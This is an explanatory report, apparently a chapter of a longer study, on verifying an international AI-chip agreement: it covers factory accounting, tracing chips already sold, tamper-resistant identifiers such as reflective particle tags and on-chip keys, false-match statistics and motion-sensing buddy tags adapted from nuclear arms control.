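In an appendix to the 2023 study of nuclear inspections, Baker sketches a complete system of chip accounts to show that methods with a track record in nuclear arms control could account for chips. Baker does not recommend adopting the system as it stands.

Countries would have to give each cutting-edge AI chip a unique identifier and any other features the agreement required. They would report the chips and the machines that make them to an international organization. They would also have to keep data-center chips at declared factories, stores, data centers and scrapping sites, except for limited periods in transit. Inspectors would look for large numbers of chips that were in undeclared places or lacked the required features.

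| How a country might cheat | Baker's main checks |
|---|---|
| Under-report what declared machines produce | Instruments on the machines, monitoring of purchases, portal monitoring |
| Run undeclared machines in a declared factory | Searches for machines, layout checks, monitoring of purchases, portal monitoring |
| Build a secret factory | Satellites and other intelligence, suppliers' sales records, short-notice inspections |
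| Remove chips from a data center or store | Checks of randomly chosen identifiers, cameras |
| Remove chips in transit | Cameras during the trip, checks at both ends |
| Pretend to destroy chips | Inspectors and cameras at the scrapping site |
| Hide chips in an undeclared data center | Intelligence, monitoring of equipment purchases, short-notice inspections |
| Hide extra chips in a declared data center | Counts, layout checks, searches of other rooms |
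| Tamper with declared chips | Examination of randomly chosen chips, cameras |

Baker would put instruments on the factory's production machines, or on their power supply, to measure output independently of the company's figures. Inspectors would then have the first number in the worked balance, the number of wafers started. They would still not know which chips were on the wafers, because the same machines also make chips for phones.

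Monitoring a fab's purchases provides a separate check on its declarations. A fab that declares 10,000 wafers but buys materials for 12,000 would have to explain the difference. Baker proposes looking for undeclared purchases of machines as well as materials, and suggests cameras or portal monitoring at suppliers where a few companies dominate the market. This should work best for specialized inputs. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.

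In layout checks, inspectors compare the building with its declared floor plan and look for hidden rooms where extra machines could run. These checks are easier in a building designed with inspection in mind, and the draft treaty notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already publishes guidelines for such designs.

The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, is a direct precedent for portal monitoring. It let each side monitor some of the other's former missile plants for thirteen years. Inspectors at the exits could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, and could ignore anything smaller.

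Inspectors at a chip factory could not rely on such a size limit, since a worker could carry out a packaged chip in a pocket. But the plant in the worked example would have to get nearly 200 chips past the inspectors every day to hide 17,700 in a quarter. Inspectors could therefore accept missing some chips, as long as they checked bags, parcels and waste as well as trucks. They would also watch for undeclared machines and parts going in. Baker proposes monitoring the exits of fabs, but the packaging plant seems a better place to look for finished chips because so little of a fab's output is for AI.

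Baker counts at least five layers of defense against hidden chips and three against tampering. Baker thinks one combination, which includes the factory instruments and the searches for undeclared machines, has at least a 90% chance of detecting each attempted violation. This is a judgment based on the nuclear record, and nobody has tested the combination in a chip factory. The layers are also not fully independent, because a host that controls the building may be able to interfere with several at once.

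Baker reasons that if a chip is in an undeclared place, someone either made it in secret or moved it from a declared place. This reasoning doesn't cover chips that their owners bought before the agreement and never declared. Factory instruments and portals can't help find these chips, so only direct searches for hidden data centers remain.

### Later proposals for monitoring production

Scher and Thiergart propose many of the same measures in a different order. The main production facilities would register with a central body, and companies would document each time they transferred or stored components. Inspectors would visit fabs to check their capacity, audit the inventory and interview employees. They might also need to examine the chip's design, because a manufacturer could build in a way to bypass any security features the agreement required. Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspections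 as highly feasible within a year, but they assume political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of their ratings.

The draft treaty is stricter and would require monitoring from the fabrication of processors and memory through testing, packaging and assembly, until the chips were in a declared data center. A factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. This puts pressure on the manufacturer to cooperate, since a factory with unreliable accounts could not keep selling chips during a dispute. But the draft leaves the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex, so it does not specify how large a discrepancy would make the accounts unreliable.

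*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware. Six include some tracking of chip production, but only two of those also include fab inspections. Without inspections, the tracking would depend heavily on the manufacturers' own figures.

Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless expect production to be one of the easier parts of an agreement to enforce. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates their packaging. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on wafers. They think a secret fab could not currently produce frontier AI chips, and that governments could halt production at the few plants involved if monitoring failed. But they did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and China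 has a growing chip industry of its own.

### Chips already sold

Even a perfect factory account covers only chips made after it starts. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate the existing stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million were counted in the total for China, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

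Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had traced only about 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it was looking just for large sites. Its figures are also rougher than a government's could be, because it has to estimate Nvidia's chip numbers partly from revenue and prices. Nvidia does not consistently report sales of each chip type, but a government could order it to hand over the records.

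Under the draft treaty, countries would have 120 days to submit a register of their clusters, and would update it at least every 90 days. They would check owners' declarations against several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. Foreign inspectors would see samples of those records and visit sites. The plan for finding and monitoring clusters starts with the largest:

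- more than 10,000 H100-equivalents by the first day
- more than 1,000 by day 10
- more than 100 by day 100
- the remaining clusters above the 16-H100 limit by the end of the second year.

This order makes sense because a few large sites hold most of the chips, but it also gives the owners of small clusters months to hide them. The draft acknowledges this and proposes that governments start locating clusters of more than 1,000 chips before the agreement takes effect, and send staff to the major data centers on the first day so that nobody can remove chips.

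Sales records are most useful as a list of chips that ought to exist. They often stop at the first buyer, and chips may since have changed owners, broken or crossed a border. A baseline inspection would turn up many smaller disputes like the Megaspeed one, and inspectors would need a rule for settling them. Without one, a company could account for any number of missing chips by saying it sold them to a company that no longer exists.

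Searching for the missing chips directly gets harder as the sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that satellites can usually pick out, unless someone works to conceal it. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance*, as Scher and Thiergart do, that small sites could share a large training run, so an agreement would have to cover them too.

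The acceptable amount of missed stock depends on the agreement's purpose. For export controls, a million older chips in unknown hands would be a disappointing start, but the authorities could still control the supply of new ones. The draft treaty has far less room for error. By its figures, 1,000 H100s could carry out a training run of the size it bans in about 12 days, and 100 could do it in about four months. Failing to find even 0.1% of those million chips could therefore be enough for a violation.

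Missing some chips in the count of those already in use matters less over time as the industry grows. Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips it makes with Google reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI. As newer chips enter the account at the factory, the missed ones become a smaller share of the world's computing power, and eventually they wear out. The same growth is a reason to start soon, because somebody will later have to find every chip sold before the account opens.

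A firm opening date would also help inspectors work out why a chip is unregistered. If the chip's model went into production after that date, either the factory account failed to record the chip or someone removed its record. If the model is older, the first count of existing stock may simply have missed the chip.

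## Giving each accelerator an identity that is hard to copy or move

An inspector can tell that a chip is unregistered only if registered chips carry something that a cheater cannot copy onto other chips. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, describe the problem with counting missiles that have no tags. If inspectors count thirty missiles at one site in January, forty at another in June and fifty at a third in December, they still don't know the total, because missiles may have moved between visits. Visiting every site on the same day would avoid this problem, but it would take many inspectors and show them where all the missiles were.

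The two sides make exactly as many tags as the treaty allows missiles and put one on each missile. Any untagged missile is then evidence of a violation, wherever it is found. This effectively turns a numerical limit into a ban on untagged items, so inspectors no longer need to know the total number of missiles.

Suppose a country hides 100 untagged missiles in an area where it may deploy tagged ones. Each inspection covers 1% of the area and has a 20% chance of spotting any given missile in that 1%. Fetter and Garwin calculate that four inspections a year would have about an 80% chance of finding an untagged missile within two years, however many tagged missiles the country has. *Tags* (Fetter and Garwin, 1990) applies the idea to a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that might limit more than 140,000 items in 21 countries, a number closer to that of chips.

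Tags cannot make up for a vague definition of what a treaty limits. In Fetter and Garwin's example of a limit on soldiers, an inspector stops an armed man in uniform who has no tag, and his government says he is a police officer, so the limit does not apply. A chip treaty would have the same problem with gaming graphics cards, some of which can also run AI models. Tags also cannot reveal a stockpile that inspectors never see. A country that knows it has untagged missiles at a site will probably delay or refuse the inspection, so Fetter and Garwin expected inspectors to see suspicious behavior more often than an untagged missile.

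### Nine requirements

Fetter and Garwin give nine requirements for a tagging system:

1. Nobody can copy a tag without detection.
2. Nobody can fool the reader into finding a valid tag where there is none.
3. Nobody can move a tag to another item without the inspecting side finding out.
4. The tag does not help the inspecting side locate weapons in real time, since it could then attack them.
5. The tag reveals only what verification requires.
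6. The system is extremely reliable and rarely raises a false alarm.
7. The tag does not interfere with the normal working of the item.
8. The tag survives every environment the item will meet, and some deliberate abuse.
9. The system is not too expensive. Hardware costing up to a few percent of the item's price might be acceptable.

Cost should be the easiest of these requirements to meet for AI chips. At the draft treaty's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 2% of one chip's price is roughly $600. Hiding the location is also less important than it was for missiles, and some governments want to know it. Heat and interference are bigger problems, because an accelerator runs hot and has a heat sink or cold plate pressed against it.

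The third requirement depends on where the tag goes. Fetter and Garwin point out that a permanent tag on a tank's fender is useless, because soldiers could unbolt the fender and use it to escort one tank after another past the inspectors. The turret is a better place, since a tank is worth little without it. On an accelerator, the heat sink is the fender and the packaged chip is the turret. (The "buddy tag" of DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, relaxes this requirement by not attaching the tag at all.)

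### Flakes in glue

The best-known tag from this work is Sandia's reflective particle tag, which is identified by the random pattern of mineral flakes set in clear adhesive. *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* (Tolk, 1992) explains the reasoning behind it, which came from Don Bauder at Sandia. Anyone with the same equipment can duplicate a designed pattern, as counterfeiters had recently done with credit card holograms. People can also copy surface features and flat patterns, however complicated, but a three-dimensional pattern that formed at random is the hardest to copy.

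The tag works as follows:

1. The inspector cleans a small patch of the item and daubs on a mixture of clear resin and hematite flakes, a shiny form of iron oxide. An ultraviolet lamp hardens the resin in a few minutes.
2. A reader lights the tag from one direction and photographs it. Only the flakes tilted at the right angle reflect light into the camera, so the picture looks like a starry sky.
3. The reader switches to a light in another direction, and different flakes shine. An early version used 20 directions, while later ones used three or four.
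4. The inspector keeps these pictures as the reference images.
5. On a later visit, the inspector puts the reader back in the same position, to within about a millimeter, and takes the pictures again.
6. Software lines up each new picture with its reference image and calculates how well they agree. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a match.

To copy the tag, a forger would have to put thousands of flakes in the right places at the right angles. To move it, someone would have to peel it off whole, and Tolk wanted an adhesive that would break into small pieces first. Inspectors also have to examine the tag under a small microscope for signs of tampering, because a rich government might spend a lot on a forgery. Tolk put the amount as high as several million dollars per tag for some systems. Experienced operators could reliably match photographs of tags by eye, but would miss the small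 differences in a careful counterfeit.

Raising the threshold makes the software less likely to accept a wrong tag but more likely to reject a genuine one. *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and McCann, 1994), a report for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, describes a reader with thresholds intended to keep both error rates below one in a million. The United States had shown the tag to Soviet negotiators in 1989, and a contractor then built ten complete systems. They worked, and the agency put them into storage.

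### How well the readers performed

In the largest published test, Gonzales, Wang and colleagues (2009) compared pictures of 244 tags with one another (*Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication*). Their software picked out distinctive spots in two pictures and looked for a shift or rotation that would line them up. The score was the percentage of spots in the new picture that lined up. In about 1.2 million comparisons, pictures of the same tag under the same light scored 45% on average and never less than 3.28%, with the lowest scores coming from out-of-focus pictures. Pictures that should not have matched averaged 0.02% and never scored more than 0.46%. Any threshold between 0.46% and 3.28% would therefore have separated the two groups without error.

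This is strong evidence that the software will not confuse two tags by accident, but it doesn't quite establish an error rate of one in a million. Even if the comparisons were independent, no errors in 1.2 million would be consistent with a true rate of about 2.5 in a million. But the comparisons reused the same 244 tags, so they were not independent. They also included no forgeries, and Gonzales and colleagues note that the software could not yet tell whether someone had altered a small part of a tag.

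Reading the tags can also fail in routine use. In *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication*, Merkle, Horak and colleagues read three tags 1,543 times, removing the camera and putting it back each time. The system correctly confirmed the tag in 86% of the trials. In the other 14% the software failed, usually because it could not read the printed label identifying the tag, so they suggested using a barcode instead. An inspector could try again after such a failure, but the time would add up over thousands of chips.

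Sandia's standard reader has to dock with a frame around the tag. In *Development of a Non-contact Reader System for Reflective Particle Tags*, Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues explain that hosts may not want anyone touching the item, and that the frame does not fit a curved surface. They developed a handheld reader that works from about 10 centimeters away. The operator lines up two crosshairs on a screen, and once they are closely enough aligned, the camera takes about 100 pictures in just over a second.

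Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues (2014), in *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags*, tested a handheld reader on two tags, using an arbitrary 5% threshold. Pictures of the same tag scored between 7.9% and 35.6%, and pictures of different tags scored close to zero. Because a handheld reader has to tolerate some tilt, it accepts flakes within about 6 degrees of the right angle, compared with 1.7 degrees for the docking reader. Smartt and colleagues tried to make up for this by recording more flakes, and their shapes, in finer detail. They calculated that the handheld system was three times as secure overall as the docking reader, but they call the calculation very rough. The only wrong tag in their test was the other of the two tags, so the calculation still needs checking against a real forgery.

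### Putting the tag on an accelerator

No source gives a standard place for a particle tag on an accelerator, but the fender problem suggests putting it across the edge of the packaged chip and the board beneath, so that lifting the chip off would break the tag. Placing the tag beside the heat sink rather than under it would let a technician change the heat sink without damaging the tag. The tags that Smartt and colleagues used were 15 millimeters square, and module makers would have to leave room for a tag of about that size on a crowded board.

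Merkle and colleagues tested how well the material sticks to circuit boards and microchips. The traditional mixture, which is nearly three quarters hematite by weight, stuck the least well of the resin mixtures they tried. They tested a newer epoxy differently, so its results cannot be compared directly, but on circuit boards the epoxy itself broke before it came off the board.

Heat is a more serious problem. The traditional resin starts to soften at around 50°C, and parts of an accelerator get hotter than this under heavy load. The tag would probably not fall off, since it adhered no worse at 71°C than at room temperature. But Tolk warned that the adhesive has to stop the flakes from moving, and a flake that turned by a few degrees would no longer shine in the right picture. A genuine tag might therefore fail inspection after a year of heating and cooling. The epoxy might avoid this, but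 Merkle and colleagues say a new material would need its own security testing. Someone should test a few tagged modules in a running data center for a year before anyone proposes tagging a million.

Tagging millions of chips by hand would also be slow. Hill and colleagues describe a sticker with a built-in disk of reflective particles, which a packaging plant could apply much faster. In their tests, matches tended to be worse when the reference picture was taken before the sticker was applied, so the plant should photograph each sticker after applying it.

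### Patterns already in the material

An intrinsic identifier is read from an item's own random physical features rather than from an attached tag. Nobody can peel it off, so it is much harder to move to another item.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed an intrinsic tagging method that uses ultrasound. A probe sends sound pulses into the material and records the echoes from tiny variations in density and stiffness below the surface. *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Nuclear Disarmament* (Good, Simpkins and colleagues, 2003) describes a test at Pantex on dummy B61 bombs. The team recorded echoes from five dummies, and then plant staff chose one, covered its label and took it to another room. The system made ten decisions about which dummy it was, all correct.

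Scores ran from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for unrelated items, with a threshold of 0.6. True matches mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.4 rather than the more typical 0.1, and the team could not explain the extra noise. The probe had to return to within half a millimeter of its earlier position, so the team built a frame that fitted against the bomb's lifting lugs. A sixth dummy had an uneven surface, and the frame did not fit it. In earlier tests on missile materials, Hill and colleagues also found that the system rarely matched two different items but rejected genuine ones too often. Good, Tanner and colleagues (2016), in *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Unique Item Identification*, later tried a different kind of probe to make the method easier to use.

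The 2003 team described the method as suitable for metal parts more than 2 millimeters thick. On many accelerators, the most obvious such part is the heat sink, but inspectors would want echoes from the packaged chip, with its layers of silicon, solder and plastic. Electronics companies already use ultrasound to look for defects in packages, so imaging one seems possible. It is less clear that the image would stay the same after years of heating and cooling. The probe also needs a water-based gel, which few data center operators would want on a circuit board.

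An item's surface texture can also identify it. Palm and De Volpi, in *Plastic-Casting Intrinsic-Surface Unique Identifier*, pressed solvent-softened plastic tape onto a patch about a centimeter square, peeled it off when it had hardened, and examined the cast under an electron microscope. The finest details they compared were about 0.03 micrometers across, far smaller than a reflective flake, so a forger would need very precise tools. But the casts have to go to a laboratory and the results take days, so a cheater could move the right item into place before they arrive. Corrosion or wear can change the surface, so the patch needs a cover.

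This might work better for chips at the packaging plant than in a data center. The plant could record the texture around each chip's serial number when it prints the number. Hill and colleagues assessed a simpler system in which inspectors used a video microscope to compare the fine structure of printed labels by eye, and they recommended finding an objective way to compare the images. A chip's serial number is often under the heat sink. Technicians clean that surface and apply fresh thermal paste whenever they remove the heat sink, which would probably spoil the texture.

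### Magnetic tags

A magnetic tag can be read without a clear view of it. *Magnetic Smart Tag (MaST) for Unique Identification* (Langlois, 2020) describes a tag containing tiny metal strips that vibrate when an antenna produces a changing magnetic field. Each strip gives off a signal at a frequency that depends on its length, and the set of frequencies identifies the tag. The tag needs a small permanent magnet but no battery. At the time, the reader was still a collection of laboratory equipment, and a handheld version was in development.

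Langlois calls the tag nearly impossible to replicate, but that may be too strong. Bauder's warning about patterns made to a design applies to an array of metal strips, unless the random differences between tags are large enough for the tag reader to detect. A cheater might also build a small transmitter that emits the same frequencies instead of copying the strips.

Such a tag would be difficult to read in a server, where the metal case, large heat sinks and often fans with their own magnets could disturb a weak magnetic signal. Temperature could be a problem too. Hill and colleagues tested a different wireless tag, made of diodes that respond to microwaves, and its signal changed so much with temperature that none of their matching methods worked. Langlois reports that gamma radiation caused no noticeable shift in the magnetic tag's frequencies, which is useful for nuclear containers but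 is little evidence of how the tag would perform in a hot server.

### What a chip already has

An accelerator usually leaves the factory with several identities. The simplest is the printed serial number, often with an electronic copy that software can read. It is quick to check and useful for finding a record, but it is easy to put on another machine, as the smugglers in Allen's testimony showed.

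A secret key is much harder to copy. The manufacturer can store one in the chip by permanently changing tiny fuses, which hold the key even with the power off. The key has two halves. The private half should never leave the chip, while the public half goes into a certificate that the manufacturer signs. To check the chip's identity:

1. The inspector sends it a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key, usually along with a statement about its software, and sends back the result. This is an attestation.
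3. The inspector uses the public key to check the signature, and the certificate to check that the key belongs to a registered chip.

Because the number is new each time, a recording of an old answer is useless. Arms-control researchers had similar ideas long before AI chips existed. Fetter and Garwin described an electronic tag with a list of secret numbers, which would report one at each inspection and then erase it. Palm and De Volpi mention a device from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that encrypted a random number with a key more than 100 bits long. The reader for that device had to hold the same secret key as the tag, but if the tag's answers can be checked with a public key, the inspector doesn't need to hold a secret that could leak.

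Each chip should have its own key. Fetter and Garwin warned that if all tags are identical, a cheater can destroy a few to learn the secret and then forge as many as it likes. With separate keys, taking one chip apart gives the cheater only one identity. If extracting the key also ruins the chip, the cheater gains very little, because the chip it could have diverted no longer works. The main dangers are an attack that extracts the key but leaves the chip working, and the theft of many keys at once from a factory that kept copies.

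*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), found that leading firms' chips already had many of the necessary features. Some companies used these features to check remotely that nobody had compromised a chip. But commercial designers do not usually plan for a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and CNAS concluded that the features would need much stronger protection. Under a treaty, the chip's owner could be such an attacker.

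### Identities from manufacturing flaws

A physical unclonable function (PUF) uses random manufacturing differences to identify a device. *Optical identification using physical unclonable functions* (Nadimi Goki, Civelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a PUF as a black box that gives its own response to each input, called a challenge. Two devices of the same design respond differently to the same challenge because no factory can make them exactly alike.

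One example uses SRAM, a common type of memory on processors. Each memory cell is meant to be symmetrical, but small flaws make it tend toward 1 or 0 when the power comes on. The pattern across many cells acts as a fingerprint. (Sandia has also used PUFs in a container seal, according to Machine Design's *High-Tech Seal Provides Another Level of Security*.)

The pattern varies slightly between readings because temperature, voltage and age affect it. To compare two readings, the checker counts the bits that differ, called the Hamming distance. Suppose a fingerprint has 256 independent bits, and 5% of them change between readings of the same chip. Two readings of that chip will differ in about 13 bits, while readings of two unrelated chips will differ in about 128. If the checker accepts differences of up to 70 bits, about halfway between, the chance of accepting an unrelated chip is less than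 one in a trillion. Real bits are not perfectly independent, so the true chance would be higher.

A chip can also turn its pattern into a secret key each time it starts, after correcting the bits that have changed. The factory then does not have to load a key, and the chip does not have to store one while it is off. This makes the key harder to steal, but "unclonable" applies only to the physical device. Nadimi Goki and colleagues point out that the digital version of the fingerprint can be copied like any other data. An attacker who reads the key while the chip is using it can make another computer give the same answers.

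### The identifiers compared

The table applies six criteria to tagging an accelerator in use. The entries are judgments, because the laboratories developed these tags for weapons and containers, and none of the tests above involved a working accelerator.

| Test | Reflective particle tag | Ultrasound or surface texture | Magnetic tag | Key or PUF in the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Traditional resin may let flakes move | Pattern may change over the years | Frequencies may shift | Key works wherever the chip does; PUF needs error correction |
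| Removing the heat sink | Fine if the tag is beside it | Cleaning may spoil the surface | Fine if the tag is beside it | No effect |
| Repair | Breaks if someone lifts the chip off the board | Stays with the part examined | Stays with the part it is fixed to | Stays with the processor |
| Speed in a dense rack | Slow, because someone has to pull out each tray | Slower, with gel or laboratory work | Unknown, because metal may block the signal | Seconds, through a cable or network |
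| Chip switched off | Works | Works | Works | Does not work |
| Theft of the key | No key to steal | No key to steal | No key, but a transmitter might imitate the tag | Thief can answer as the chip |

Reading speed may be less of an obstacle for physical tags than it seems. If an inspector needed two minutes per chip, a rack of 72 would take almost two and a half hours. A million chips would take about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for 17 people, not counting travel. Having to shut down and open each server would be a greater burden on the owner. For chips in crates or storage, physical tags have the advantage because, unlike keys, they work without power.

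### A key is not an object

The two kinds of identity also prove different things. A correct signature proves that something with the right key received the inspector's number, but not that it was the chip in front of the inspector. A host could put an empty module in the rack and relay the number to the real chip in another building. It could also extract the key, move the chip and leave an ordinary computer to sign in its place. Fetter and Garwin's second requirement is meant to prevent this, and they warned specifically about someone rerouting the signals between a reader and a tag.

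A physical tag has the opposite weakness. A matching pattern proves that a particular piece of material is present and, if the tag is in the right place, that nobody has separated the chip from its board, but it doesn't show that the chip works. A burned-out accelerator would pass, and so might one whose owner had replaced the silicon without disturbing the tag.

It makes sense to bind the tag to the module's key. At the packaging plant or module factory, the manufacturer would put the serial number, the public key and the tag's reference images in one record and sign it. During an inspection, the inspector would compare the tag with the images, then connect directly to that module and ask for a signature. The tag and the signature would both have to match the same record, so a cheater would need both the right key and a copy of the tag to pass off a substitute module.

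This would not completely rule out a relay, because a real tagged module could contain hidden wiring that passed the question to another chip. The inspector could disconnect the server's other cables first. The inspector could also ask the chip to alternate between heavy work and idling in a random pattern, then check whether the module's power use or temperature follows that pattern, though this method would need testing. If it does, at least something in the module is responding. This is like asking a worker to wave a particular hand at a monitoring camera.

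Binding also doesn't have to mean doing both checks every time. Inspectors could use the electronic check often and on every chip that is running, then open a random sample of servers to look at the tags. (Timing the replies to learn roughly where a chip is can help too, but that is a separate check with its own weaknesses.)

### Checking one record or a million

An inspector can check a chip's identity against one record or against all of them. If the owner says it is chip 48,213, the inspector compares it with that chip's record. The inspector searches the whole register for a match when a chip has no readable serial number.

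Suppose the system wrongly matches two unrelated items once in a million comparisons, the limit that Hill and colleagues describe. That error rate is very safe for a single comparison, but the risk grows when the system searches many records. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a search of *N* records is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the error rate. For a million records, that is about 63%.

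| Records searched | False matches expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 20.2 million | 20 | Almost 100% |

The last row uses Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of the number of frontier AI chips in the world. A false match is serious because it makes an unregistered chip look registered. To keep the chance of a false match below 1% in a search of a million records, the error rate per comparison would have to be about one in 100 million, far lower than the tests of any of these tags can support.

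Adding a second picture would make false matches rarer. If its errors were independent of the first picture's, the two together would wrongly match once in a trillion comparisons, and the chance of a false match among a million records would fall to one in a million. Gonzales and colleagues found that pictures of one tag under two different lights differ as much as pictures of two different tags, so accidental matches may well be close to independent. A good enough forgery would pass under every light, however, so deliberate false matches would not be independent.

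Checking a chip against one record is simpler than searching the full register. Anyone can copy a serial number, but the inspector can still use it to find the record to check, and the tag or key on a chip with a copied number will not match that record. The owner should therefore have to identify the record before the inspector checks the chip. A chip with no readable number would count as unregistered until the owner did so, and inspectors would search the full register only for leads.

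## Counting with tags that are not attached

An inspector has to get close to an item to check a tag attached to it, and some hosts will not allow that. Engineers at Sandia ran into this problem with missiles, and in the early 1990s they proposed the buddy tag, a motion-sensing token that the host keeps near an accountable item without attaching it. When inspectors visit a site, the host must show one tag for every item they find there. The host can show any tag for any item, so a tag does not identify a particular item.

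In *Buddy Tag's Motion Sensing and Analysis Subsystem*, Jordan gives two reasons a host might dislike attached tags. Inspectors would need direct access to a major part of the missile, which is awkward when the missile is in a silo or a climate-controlled canister. The tags would also let them recognize the same missile each time they saw it, and if they kept seeing it in a repair shop, they would learn something about its reliability.

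Sandia and Princeton University rebuilt the tag between 2015 and 2017, this time for warheads. The US State Department paid for the project, which cost only $150,000 and produced a demonstration device.

### From issue to destruction

In the plan DeLand and colleagues describe, the inspecting country gives the host one tag for each item the host has declared. The host distributes them so that every site has as many tags as items. *Buddy Tag CONOPS and Requirements* (Brotz, DeLand and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier version that set the number of tags at the treaty limit instead. Under that rule, a host below the limit would have spare tags. A matching count would be evidence that the host was within the limit, but not that its declaration was accurate.

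Between inspections, the host operates mostly as normal, and the inspectors don't see it move warheads or tags. It can keep all of a site's tags in one storeroom, but when it moves a warhead to another site, it must move a tag too.

An inspection would then go as follows:

1. The inspectors name a site. The host immediately stops warheads and tags from entering or leaving, which the designers call a stand-down.
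2. Within a short time limit, the host sets out the tags and switches them on. From then on, each tag detects whether anyone moves it.
3. The inspectors arrive, perhaps a day or two later. They check that each tag is genuine, that nobody has opened it and that it has not moved.
4. They count the warheads by eye, without touching them, and compare the count with the number of tags.
5. They look into other spaces big enough to hold a warhead, and confirm that any containers the host calls empty really are.

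The time limit in step 2 must be too short for anyone to bring a tag from another site, because a tag that is off cannot detect the trip. If the inspectors plan to visit only some of the storage areas, the host must also say which tags cover which area. Otherwise it could use the same tags for whichever area they chose.

DeLand and colleagues give the example of a host that has declared 50 warheads across two sites but has 60. It has only 50 tags, so if it matches tags to warheads at one site, the other will be ten short. Inspectors who pick a site at random therefore have at least an even chance of finding a shortage. Tags also help an honest host. If it sends a few warheads to an unexpected third site for maintenance, the tags that travel with them show that they belong to the declared total.

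When the host gives up a warhead, it returns a tag or the two sides destroy a tag together. Otherwise, the host could use the leftover tag to cover a warhead it had secretly kept. Inspectors would have to confirm separately that the host had given up the warhead.

### Detecting slow, careful movement

The motion sensor has to detect a government team moving a tag as gently as it can, but ignore a passing truck. Jordan's version could detect an acceleration of 10 µg, or ten millionths of gravity's. That sensitivity matters because small accelerations add up. A tag that sped up at 10 µg for twelve hours and slowed down at the same rate for another twelve would travel about 180 kilometers, with a top speed of around 15 kilometers per hour. No truck on a real road could move that smoothly, and Jordan judged that a government couldn't move a tag that smoothly either.

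Jordan's software detected movement without working out where the tag had gone. It added up the accelerations twice, which converts them into distances, and kept only movements that took between about one second and 100 seconds. This removed gravity, most vibration, and the slow drift that temperature causes in the sensors. The software then combined the three directions into one number and raised an alarm if it passed a threshold. Tapping the box hardly affected the number, but trying to move the box very slightly set off the alarm at once. The filter would remove a perfectly steady push along with gravity, so the method works only if nobody can move a tag that steadily.

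Jordan recorded a 60,000-pound truck crossing a speed bump about 1.2 meters from the sensor, and a locomotive passing at 45 miles per hour less than 4 meters away. After filtering, a 10 µg acceleration still stood out clearly from both. Military aircraft flying overhead had little effect.

The Sandia and Princeton team based its requirement on distance instead. Its tag had to signal any movement of more than one meter and ignore any of less than 0.75 meters. DeLand and colleagues call these figures somewhat arbitrary, since a tag from another site would have traveled kilometers. In an internal Sandia review, three experts, including Jordan, suggested going back to acceleration. They also pointed out that a cheater might move the tag a little, turn it around and move it again, so that software measuring only straight-line movement would record the second move as canceling the first. The tag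 therefore has to sense rotation too.

The prototype used an inertial measurement unit, a package of motion sensors like those in navigation systems, that could register changes as small as 2 µg. It cost $8,600. A $15 sensor that the team considered was 500 times coarser. A Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, analyzed the readings, and six lithium-ion cells could run everything for just over a day. Three lights gave the result:

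- Yellow meant that the tag had not moved so far, but had not yet been on for the required time, perhaps 24 or 48 hours.
- Green meant that the time was up and the tag had not moved.
- Red meant a violation.

The battery would therefore have lasted through a 24-hour stand-down but probably not a 48-hour one. The team wanted a tag that could last ten years. Jordan recommended keeping the tag off between inspections, which makes the ten-year goal much easier to reach and also keeps the tag from collecting data about the host's routine.

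The electronics sat in a two-part aluminum box with a seal and a small window for the lights. The designers planned to identify each box with a reflective particle tag. The box is as important as the sensor, because a host who can open it unnoticed can make the light green, and a host who can copy it can make as many tags as they like. The reviewers said the final design would need to be tested by trying to defeat both the box and the identifier.

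A reviewer suggested replacing the expensive sensor with a GPS receiver, which costs less than $20 and is accurate to about 2.5 meters, easily enough to tell one site from another. But GPS works poorly inside thick-walled buildings, and a host that controls the building could broadcast false signals.

### How well the tag has performed

The published tests give encouraging results on background noise but much weaker evidence on cheating. DeLand and colleagues described their first runs, against industrial noise, as only initial tests. They still needed to try slower vibrations and find the smallest acceleration the tag could detect. Glaser, DeLand and colleagues (2017), in *Development and Demonstration of a Buddy-Tag Prototype*, then tested the complete device in noisy conditions. *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals* (2020), by Glaser and Kütt, describes a simpler version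 with a low-noise accelerometer and extensive indoor and outdoor measurements.

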